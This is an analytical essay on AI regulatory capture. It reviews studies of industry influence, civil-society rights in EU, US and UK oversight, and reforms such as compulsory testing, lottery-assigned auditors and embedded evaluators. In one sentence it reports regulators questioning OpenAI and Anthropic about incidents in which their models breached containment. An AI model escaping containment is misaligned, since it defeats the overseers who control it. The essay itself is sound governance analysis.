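Most of the experts did not think industry had captured US AI policy. None suggested that companies were seeking capture through governance structures, meaning the way a government sets up its regulators and divides power between them. At the time, no government in the US, the UK or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so companies had much less reason to care who would enforce them.

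*Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, reports that much of the industry fought California's SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill covered only the most advanced models. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg backed new political spending worth tens of millions of dollars, and President Trump signed an executive order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI. Whether Washington or the states should regulate AI is a matter of governance structure, so the same experts would probably answer the question about governance structures differently today. A different answer would not make the order a case of capture.

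Accusations of capture have also become more direct. In July 2025 the AI Now Institute and more than 90 other groups launched a rival to the White House's AI Action Plan, saying the White House plan "is written by Big Tech interests". *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed what companies and others had asked the White House to put in its plan, and found that the private sector broadly supported light regulation but was "far from monolithic". The study predates the plan, so it does not show whose requests the plan met. Even a close match with the companies' requests would be weak evidence of capture, because the administration already favoured light regulation.

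### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for influence in news reports. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology and "playing victim". They then read 100 articles and recorded 249 instances of them.

The articles came from two different samples. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection of 100 articles about regulation and capture that they had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from Reuters. The researchers searched Google News for AI policy stories published around four events: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. They kept the 683 Reuters stories with certain words in the headline, such as "OpenAI", "Musk" or "antitrust". They judged 181 of these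 relevant based on their headlines, then sampled 75 of the 181.

The choice of sample made a large difference to the overall rate. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, or about 12% of all 100. If the researchers had used 75 forum articles and 25 from Reuters, the same rates would have given about 31% overall, so neither overall figure is an estimate of how common lobbying is.

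The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people coded each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their differences and agreed on a final list. In one case, a coder thought that the French AI company Mistral was coercing the German government by forming a partnership with a German defence start-up. The other disagreed, and they dropped the coercion label. Discussion is a reasonable way to correct mistakes, but another pair of coders could have ended up with a different list.

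Even perfect coding would not measure how often companies succeed. Suppose ten companies publicly oppose a bill, a newspaper runs a story on each, and the legislature passes the bill unchanged. The count rises by ten. If another company privately persuades an official to drop a clause and no journalist finds out, the count stays the same, even though only this company changed the rule.

The count does not measure harm either. A report of the dinner would add one to the total even if the clause was badly drafted and the public is better off without it.

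Some of the mechanisms do not involve influencing policymakers. Apart from the category for public debate and research, the most common category was "elusion of law", which includes disregarding or misinterpreting copyright and privacy law. A company that breaks a privacy law has not captured the regulator unless it also influenced the decision not to punish it.

Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more active, or journalists may have become more interested in their activities. News is an awkward source for this subject because companies can also influence coverage, and the count will be lower if they suppress unfavourable stories. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67% of quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

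Birhane and colleagues show that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics. They accept that their data cannot show effects on regulation, yet they conclude that their findings show "the breadth and depth of regulatory capture" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. The list of tactics is still useful to an investigator deciding where to look.

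### What companies cite in public comments

A US agency generally has to publish a draft of a new rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before issuing the final version. Agencies also ask for comments when they want information or are writing guidance. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned of "information capture", in which well-resourced groups gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material.

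*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea using 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, though one of its results tables counts only 26 dockets. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. The researchers dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

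| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

A business comment of average length typically cited about four sources, and a civil society comment of the same length would cite about nine. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

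These results weaken the claim that companies can capture agencies just by flooding them with information in comments. If this were their main tactic, one would expect business comments to cite technical sources unusually often, but they cited them unusually rarely. Officials also received plenty of evidence from other groups, which they could use to check the companies' claims.

However, the comparison is between comments of the same length, and long comments are one way to overwhelm an agency. In Tran and colleagues' model, doubling a comment's length multiplies the number of sources it cites by about 2.4. A business comment twice as long as a university comment would therefore cite as many sources, but the official would have twice as much to read.

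Citations also don't capture information that only the company has, since a developer that describes its own unpublished test results may have nothing to cite. Companies can also leave some of the citing to trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of the citations that commenters made to their own publications. Ten were businesses, but 13 were civil society organisations and nine were universities. An official who wants independent evidence should therefore check who produced a source, regardless of who submitted it.

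Public comments are only the visible part of the process. Tran and colleagues note that the industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Their data do not cover these channels or private meetings, and a company that can explain its position to an official in person has less need to cite sources in its public comments. Industry employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite.

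It is also unclear how much comments affect final rules. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules on all subjects, issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text about two thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. But earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and others found that businesses disproportionately influenced final rules, so a business comment with few sources may still have more influence than a well-documented one from a university.

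### Influence through safety research and shared assumptions

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that work on AI safety can shift attention from binding law to voluntary standards that the industry controls. One of its examples is Anthropic's response to SB 1047, which cited the immaturity of AI evaluations as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques are ineffective or that companies use them insincerely. This makes their argument more plausible but harder to test. Evaluations were immature in 2024, so an honest adviser might have recommended the same thing.

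Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that its development was inevitable, and that American companies were advancing American values. Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry. But one of the main examples is an Nvidia executive saying at the third hearing that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same metaphor at the first. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper's list labels eight of the 21 simply as industry and gives five more partial or past ties to it, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a letter calling for a pause in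 AI development. The hearings are good evidence that senators and companies shared assumptions, but not of who persuaded whom.

### Where the studies agree and clash

| Study | Evidence | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Which channels experts consider important | Influence the experts had not noticed |
| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | Tactics that journalists reported | Influence that stayed private |
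| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 public comments | Sources that commenters cited | Meetings, lobbying and uncited information |
| Yew and Judge | Company statements and technologies | Nothing numerical; it offers an argument | Whether officials were persuaded |
| Leach | Six Senate hearings | Themes shared by witnesses and senators | Where senators got their ideas |

The studies agree most about framing. Agenda-setting was the experts' most common answer, attempts to shape debate and research were the largest category in the news articles, and Leach found shared narratives in the Senate. The design of two of the studies partly produced this agreement, which makes it weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues put agenda-setting on the list they showed to interviewees, and 10 of Birhane and colleagues' 27 mechanisms are in the category about debate and research, compared with four for direct influence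 on policy.

Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned information overload, the tactic of flooding agencies with technical material, and Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in public comments. Neither study suggests that it is the main way AI companies influence policy.

Lobbying came up in most of the interviews but hardly any of the Reuters articles. Both results could be accurate, because routine lobbying rarely makes the news and people who work in policy see it all the time.

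The findings of the two studies that discuss whether capture has already happened conflict more seriously. Birhane and colleagues published two years after Wei and colleagues, but the gap doesn't fully explain the difference, because their first set of Reuters articles, from October 2023 to February 2024, covers the weeks when Wei and colleagues held their interviews. Most of the experts interviewed looked at US policy in that period and did not see capture. Birhane and colleagues looked at news from the US, the UK and the EU and recorded "capture mechanisms" in most articles, partly because they counted attempts as well as results.

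None of the five studies links industry influence to a change in an AI rule. Tran and colleagues could not test for such a link because many of the dockets they studied have not yet led to a regulation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI might be a better case to study. Birhane and colleagues cite a commentary claiming that the code's drafters, with industry participation, weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. A researcher could compare the successive drafts with what companies and others requested to see whose requests the drafters followed.

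## What public-interest groups can do in AI oversight now

Tripartism would let a public-interest group read the regulator's files, join its negotiations with companies, and go to court if the regulator failed to act. AI oversight already includes parts of all three rights, but they mostly belong to different people.

| Arrangement | Information | Part in decisions | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
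| EU advisory forum | Briefings from the AI Office | Gives advice, mostly on request | None |
| EU scientific panel | Up to three members can read a developer's documents for a set task | Advises the AI Office | Can send an alert, which the AI Office may close |
| EU Code of Practice (drafting) | Drafts and minutes | Comments and plenary meetings | None |
| EU complaints | None | None | Anyone can complain about an AI system |
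| EU representative actions | A court can order disclosure | Can negotiate a settlement | Approved consumer groups can sue |
| US federal agencies | Records requests, with exemptions | Comments on proposed rules | Can sue over withheld records |
| California and New York | What developers publish | None in enforcement | Only the attorney general can seek penalties |
| UK | Records requests, with exemptions | None in testing | None specific to frontier AI |

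### The EU's advisory forum and scientific panel

The Commission appointed both bodies in June 2026. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), describes the forum as the only formal body with a mandated role for civil society under the AI Act. The forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests.

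ECNL, which has a staff member on the forum, counts 36 registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total. This is only a rough guide to the balance, since a trade association can be a non-profit and a university may not count as one.

The forum also started late. Applications closed in September 2025, and seven months later a group of organisations complained that they had still not heard the results (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, 2026). The forum first met on 19 June, weeks before the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

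The forum advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board when they ask, but neither has to follow its advice. The Commission must also consult the forum before requesting standards or drafting common specifications, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains. This consultation could matter if the Commission wanted to replace a weak standard from JTC 21, although CEN and CENELEC, whose work it would be replacing, are permanent members of the forum.

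The scientific panel has more power, but its 60 experts serve as individuals and do not represent the public. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare their interests and any relevant interests of close family members. The regulation sets no waiting period, so an expert could join a developer immediately after leaving the panel.

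The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert needs the support of a majority of all 60 members, so if 15 did not vote, 31 of the remaining 45 (69%) would have to agree. The AI Office then has two weeks to act on the alert or close it, but it can pause that deadline by asking for more information.

A third of the panel's members must support any request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office can refuse a request it considers unnecessary or disproportionate. Only the expert leading the task and up to two contributors may read the documents. If the panel based an alert on them, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed would have to come from people who had not seen them. The Commission pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative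 are unpaid.

The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert. It contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This access is useful, but it depends on the AI Office wanting the panel's help.

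### Complaints and lawsuits in the EU

Anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. Article 85, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, requires the authority to take the complaint into account but does not require it to give the complainant a decision. EU data protection law is stronger, because complainants can go to court if they hear nothing from the authority for three months.

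The right to complain is weakest for the most capable models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which require developers to document and test general-purpose models and reduce their risks. Only "downstream providers", who build their own AI systems on such a model, can complain about those breaches, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires them to explain why they qualify. A start-up that uses a model in its customer service software could therefore complain that the developer had skipped a risk assessment, but a civil liberties group could not. The group might try to qualify by releasing a small AI tool built on the model, though the AI Office might not accept this.

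Groups without a right to complain can still campaign. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three organisations urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rely on self-declarations.

Equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights come closer to having the right to information that tripartism calls for. Under the amended Article 77, published by the Council of the European Union, they can get documentation about an AI system from the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for it if necessary. If disabled applicants suspected that recruitment software was rejecting them unfairly, an equality body could read the software's technical file. Equality bodies are part of the state, but they don't depend on AI companies' cooperation for most of their work.

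Approved consumer organisations can sue companies over breaches of the AI Act. Article 110 of the Act adds it to the laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, which lets these organisations ask a court to make a company stop a breach or compensate consumers. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence. But the directive protects only consumers, so it probably does not cover job applicants. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, organisations can mostly sue only over banned practices and transparency rules.

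### Unequal access to the Code of Practice

Almost 1,000 participants could comment on drafts of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and attend plenary meetings. Model developers could do both and also attend separate workshops, which Corporate Europe Observatory criticised. The group complained that other participants had largely been left to vote on questions in an online tool.

The Commission justified this by saying that developers were the main companies that would have to follow the code, and it promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. This is a reasonable answer on technical questions, but someone who only reads the minutes can't reply to a developer's argument during the meeting. Tripartism includes the public-interest group in the negotiation for this reason.

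### Rights in the United States and Britain

American public-interest groups can comment on proposed federal rules, and Tran and colleagues found that these groups' comments cite far more sources than businesses' do. But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, so they usually have no proposed rule to comment on when it chooses a test or decides whether to publish a result.

A group could use the Freedom of Information Act to request CAISI's draft reports and the developer's messages about them, the records most likely to reveal capture. However, the government can withhold confidential business information, and drafts often fall under an exemption for internal deliberations. The group could sue over a refusal, but lawsuits take time and money.

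Only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but developers' incident reports and confidential risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Employees have stronger rights than outside groups. In California, whistleblowers protected by SB 53 can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. In Europe, people with a professional connection to a provider can report it and answer follow-up questions anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Public-interest groups have no inside knowledge of their own to report, but they can help whistleblowers find lawyers.

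Britain gives public-interest groups no formal role in testing frontier models. They can request government records, subject to exemptions for commercial interests and national security, and send evidence to parliamentary committees. Designated consumer bodies such as Which? can also make a "super-complaint" about a market that harms consumers, and the competition authority must respond within 90 days. This procedure works better for complaints about unfair prices than about dangerous models, but unlike Article 85 of the EU AI Act, it guarantees a reply by a deadline.

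### Safety representatives in workplaces

Workers have much stronger rights over safety. Since 1978, British unions have been able to appoint safety representatives at any employer that recognises the union. The representatives can inspect the workplace, and government inspectors must tell them about their findings and what they plan to do about them. In the Australian state of Victoria, an elected representative can order an employer to fix a hazard. The employer must then comply or, within seven days, ask an inspector to review the order.

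The best evidence that this affects enforcement comes from Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang, who compared American workplaces where a union narrowly won a representation election with workplaces where it narrowly lost. Such close results are nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning led to more inspections, more of them with a worker's representative present, more citations and larger penalties. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's prediction that inspectors are tougher when a third party is watching. But a union changes a workplace in other ways too, so the study does not isolate the effect of having a representative at the inspection.

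It is less clear how much safer workers become. In 1995 Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl compared British factories where unions chose all the worker representatives on a joint safety committee with factories where managers dealt with safety alone. The first group had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers, but employers who accept such committees may be more careful anyway. Alison Morantz found that unionised American coal mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries than other mines between 1993 and 2010, but reported more injuries overall. Stronger oversight can make an industry look more dangerous because people report more of what goes wrong.

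AI developers' employees could play a similar role, but they have weaker incentives to do so than factory workers, who protect themselves when they report a dangerous machine. An engineer who reports a dangerous model may be protecting strangers and reducing the value of their own shares.

### Paid intervenors in California

When the California Public Utilities Commission sets electricity prices, the utilities bring lawyers and economists. Since the 1980s, groups representing customers have been able to claim the cost of their own experts at market rates. A group qualifies if it could not otherwise afford to take part and makes a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utility pays and then recovers the money from its customers.

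Awards have typically totaled several million dollars a year. California's state auditor found in 2013 that the commission generally followed the law when making awards but often took too long.

The effect of these payments is hard to measure because the commission never decides the same case with and without a paid group. Florida, which has a permanent, state-funded consumer advocate, offers a rough comparison. Stephen Littlechild found that, over roughly 25 years, settlements involving the advocate accounted for about three quarters of the price cuts from reviews of utilities' earnings. The advocate may have settled the cases in which cuts were easiest to win, so the figure does not show how large the cuts would have been without it.

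In California's system, a contribution generally counts only if the commission adopts at least part of what the group argued, so a captured commission could reject all the group's arguments and then refuse to pay for them. A group can lose money even under an honest commission. A group that spends $400,000 on each case and recovers all of it in three cases out of four still loses an average of $100,000 a case.

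Money would also achieve little if groups had no proceeding to take part in. The utilities commission holds hearings where groups can present evidence and question the company's witnesses. New York's AI office will receive developers' filings, but the law does not provide for a hearing on them.

### Which safeguards answer which obstacles

Trade secrets are probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers apply for internal data from the largest online platforms. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. A similar scheme could let a public-interest group's experts read a developer's Model Report.

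Unlike vetting, competition between groups would help members judge representatives who have read secret findings. If two groups with different outlooks each sent a reader, and each could state publicly whether it agreed with the regulator's conclusion, a developer would have to win over both. The statements would not need to reveal anything dangerous.

Public funding is the obvious way to pay for expertise. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee in government costs $350,000 a year, so a team of three would cost just over $1 million a year. The EU already spends about four times that on the four stakeholder organisations it funds to work on standards, though that money covers all products, not just AI. A small group would need some of the money in advance, which California's system does not provide.

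Private funding creates conflicts of interest. The forum's non-commercial co-chair works for the European arm of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that has long listed large technology companies among its donors. Much of the work on AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving, whose backers have a stake in Anthropic. Neither fact shows that any group has treated a company leniently. A group that refused both kinds of money might be unable to hire experts.

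The Representative Actions Directive contains a rule that AI overseers could copy. Before an organisation can sue in another member state, it must show that it is independent, has procedures to stop businesses with an interest in the case from influencing it, and publishes its sources of funding. A similar rule for AI oversight would not stop a group from taking a developer's money for other work, but outsiders would know about it.

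Ayres and Braithwaite propose that when a public-interest group is captured, a rival should be able to take its seat. The advisory forum drew 700 applications, so there are probably plenty of rivals. But the forum advises the Commission, which also chooses its members, so a group that wants a second two-year term has a reason not to annoy the Commission. If non-profit organisations elected the non-commercial members instead, those members would no longer have that reason.

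## Proposals to make overseers less dependent on developers

Public-interest groups can contest what overseers do, but they still depend on what the overseers find. Most other reforms would change the overseers themselves by taking decisions away from developers, such as whether to hand over a model, which auditor to hire and what the public gets to read.

### Agencies that can test without asking

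A law could require developers to give a testing agency each frontier model, including a version without safeguards, by a fixed date, and impose daily fines for delay. The agency would also need public computing resources, so that it did not rely on credits from the companies it was testing, and salaries high enough to attract qualified staff.

Making overseers less dependent on developers is more practical than it sounds because there are few frontier developers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues against a central regulator but accepts that, with so few firms involved, the law can follow frontier development without a massive increase in the state's capacity. Ball's possible safeguards even include giving models to the government for national security tests before release.

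The Institute for Progress and Representative Jay Obernolte both want a much larger American testing centre. Higher pay has a precedent: in 2002, Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay above the normal federal scale to match the banking regulators.

Cooling-off periods are harder to design well. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they recently supervised. Marc Law and Cheryl Long's 2011 study of state utility commissioners found that those in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to take private-sector jobs afterwards, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. For an AI tester on $195,000 with a $2 million job offer, waiting a year at the government salary would cost about $1.8 million, or nine years' pay, so some good candidates would never join. The agency could limit the ban to developers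 whose models the person had tested, but after a few years most testers would have tested models from nearly every developer.

Giving an agency more power also gives others more reason to influence it. Compulsory access would stop a developer from refusing testers access to its models, but it would not stop a political appointee from shelving the testers' report. As of December 2026, only the EU's agency can require developers to provide access to a model, while the American and British agencies cannot.

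### Auditors paid from a common levy

Gujarat's auditors became much more honest when plants could no longer choose or pay them and others re-checked their work.

A similar scheme for AI might cover eight large developers with combined annual revenues of $200 billion. A public body would use a lottery to assign each developer an auditor for three years. Each audit would cost $5 million a year and the re-checks would cost $15 million a year in total, so the levy would have to raise $55 million a year, or 0.0275% of revenue. The table compares this with a system in which each developer pays for its own audit.

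| Developer's revenue | Pays for its own audit | Pays a share of the levy |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 million (0.01% of revenue) | $13.75 million (0.0275%) |
| $600 million | $5 million (0.83%) | $165,000 (0.0275%) |

Suppose each audit produces 40 findings, such as whether the company monitored every copy of a model, and a second team re-checks ten of them at random. An auditor who falsifies one finding has a 25% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies four has a 70% chance.

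If hiding one problem saves the developer $60 million by avoiding a delay, and the chance of exposure is 25%, the fine must be at least $240 million to deter it. That is far above California's maximum, but the EU could impose it on any company with turnover of at least $8 billion.

Most of the deterrence against dishonest audits has to come from fining the developer, unless lawmakers make lying a crime for auditors. If an auditor expected $5 million in profit from future assignments and had a 25% chance of being caught lying, the risk of losing that profit would deter it only from accepting favours worth less than $1.25 million. A developer with $60 million at stake could offer more.

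Accounting provides some evidence on the re-checks. After the Enron scandal, the United States set up a board to inspect auditors, funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out, which let Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that the board could and could not inspect. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Clients still chose and paid these auditors, so inspection seems to help even when auditors are not assigned to clients.

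Assignment has a discouraging history. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the system.

The scheme would also make the public body a target for lobbying, since developers that could not choose their auditors might try to influence which firms qualified for the lottery. With only a handful of credible AI evaluators, adding one lenient firm to the list would noticeably raise every developer's chance of drawing a lenient auditor.

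The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, would require independent audits, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step but argues that it needs truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

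### Private regulators with a public licence

Some reformers doubt that any government agency can keep up with AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the goals and license private regulators to work out how to reach them. A government might set a maximum accident rate, for example, and each AI company would have to hire a licensed regulator. A regulator whose clients missed the goal could lose its licence.

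In Ball's version, a developer can choose to meet a heightened standard of care, and a private body checks that it does. In return, the developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The government could authorise any number of these bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance.

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, followed a similar plan. Under the bill's original version, the attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and the developers they certified would have had a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the Senate that year, and its two-year session has now ended.

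These schemes could bring in experts whom governments cannot afford, and an approach that failed would not bind the whole industry. But developers would be choosing their own regulators, and the most lenient one might attract the most customers. If each of five private regulators had an independent 80% chance of rejecting a dangerous model, a developer that could try all five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding one that accepted it, compared with 20% if it were assigned one at random.

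Europe has seen something like this with medical devices, whose makers can choose among government-approved private certifiers in any member state. In 2012, reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant based on models that manufacturers had withdrawn, and found a certifier that seemed ready to approve it. The EU later tightened its supervision of the certifiers.

Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from bad regulators, which works best when failures are common enough to show which regulators are bad. If a strict regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a lenient regulator's clients had a 2% chance, the strict regulator would have a 95% chance of a clean record after five years and the lenient one would have a 90% chance.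 Their records would probably look identical.

The government could learn more by re-testing some of the models each private regulator had approved. It would need its own testers to do this, so private regulation would reduce the need for state capacity without removing it.

### Evaluators with a legal right to enter

Embedded evaluators can see more than outsiders, but only while the company gives them access. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed changing this by law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human involvement, and slower progress across the industry.

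*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal that would require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would also test frontier models. The government could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

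The principles that Stanton quotes give evaluators a right to enter but do not mention a right to publish. METR had similar access, but Anthropic still redacted most of METR's best evidence. A statute could let evaluators publish any passage unless the developer persuaded a judge or an independent official, within a short deadline, that it was dangerous or contained a trade secret. The regulator would receive the full report either way.

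Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators publicly verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This would give evaluators specific claims to check, but a developer could avoid being proved wrong by claiming less, so the law would have to specify some of the claims.

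US nuclear regulators have long had the right to enter power plants without asking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases inspectors at every operating plant and publishes their reports. In 2001, its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait, and the NRC agreed to let it run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost.

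Inspectors had been at the plant throughout, so access alone did not prevent deference. But someone independent of the managers could investigate and publish, which is how the public learned why the NRC had waited. Compulsory embedding would also let more people learn a developer's secrets, and rivals or foreign governments could try to recruit them.

For now the plan is a list of principles, and Congress has not acted on it. Democrats, who will take control of both houses in January, say they want AI legislation, but a professor at Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto it.

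### Several overseers and a public record of contacts

In a 1999 paper, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed that splitting information between two regulators can make it cheaper to keep both honest, because each has less to offer the firm. It also helps if each overseer can act alone, because a developer must then silence all of them to suppress a finding. If three overseers each have an independent 20% chance of agreeing to do so, the developer has a 0.8% chance of silencing all three.

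If three oversight bodies could each block a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one, about 27% of safe models would be blocked. It would make more sense to let several bodies test models and publish the results, but give only one the power to block.

AI developers must not be able to choose which overseer supervises them. In 2007 the American mortgage lender Countrywide chose a new regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

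The United States may lose the overlap between state and federal oversight. The FRONTIER Act is meant to set uniform national standards so that companies do not face different rules in different states. Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A single standard would be cheaper to follow, but if the federal government enforced it weakly, California could no longer make up for it.

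Disclosing contacts between officials and companies costs much less. For most pending rules, anyone who lobbies the Federal Communications Commission must file a public summary of their arguments, usually within two business days. Kimberly Krawiec (2013) used agencies' meeting logs to show that the financial industry dominated meetings about the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. An AI testing agency could go further by publishing each draft report, with the developer's comments, after a delay. Such records are better evidence of contact than of influence, and companies may respond by moving sensitive conversations to private social events.

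### Does the risk of capture argue for less regulation?

One could also conclude from these vulnerabilities that governments should regulate AI less. Ball considers a centralised regulator "suboptimal" for practical reasons and because of political economy, which includes the incentives that produce capture. Companies have a strong incentive to capture a single agency with power over every model. If one succeeds, the damage extends to the whole industry, and nobody can test whether a different approach works better.

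David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks AI companies should be disciplined through product liability lawsuits and should not need official approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability has two advantages as a defence against capture. Judges and juries change from case to case, so a company can't spend years cultivating them, and courts can order it to hand over internal emails.

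But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer with $100 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on preventing the disaster. Liability works better for smaller, more frequent harms. The EU is also extending it, with stricter product liability rules from 9 December.

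Ball and Sacks also disagree. Ball would protect developers from some lawsuits if they accept private oversight, which would weaken the discipline that Sacks relies on lawsuits to impose. In another passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability.

### Is Amodei's plan itself capture?

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs can absorb its fixed costs and start-ups can't. Sacks also said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Amodei (2026) had already noted in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of capture.

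Sacks's argument about motive is reasonable. Anthropic already hosts METR and describes its recent voluntary steps as a start on following the plan, so a law based on the plan would probably require more change from some rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances could preserve its lead.

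Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. Amodei suggests a waiting period before developers can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would affect the leading developer first and give others time to catch up. The government could also stop Anthropic's training runs.

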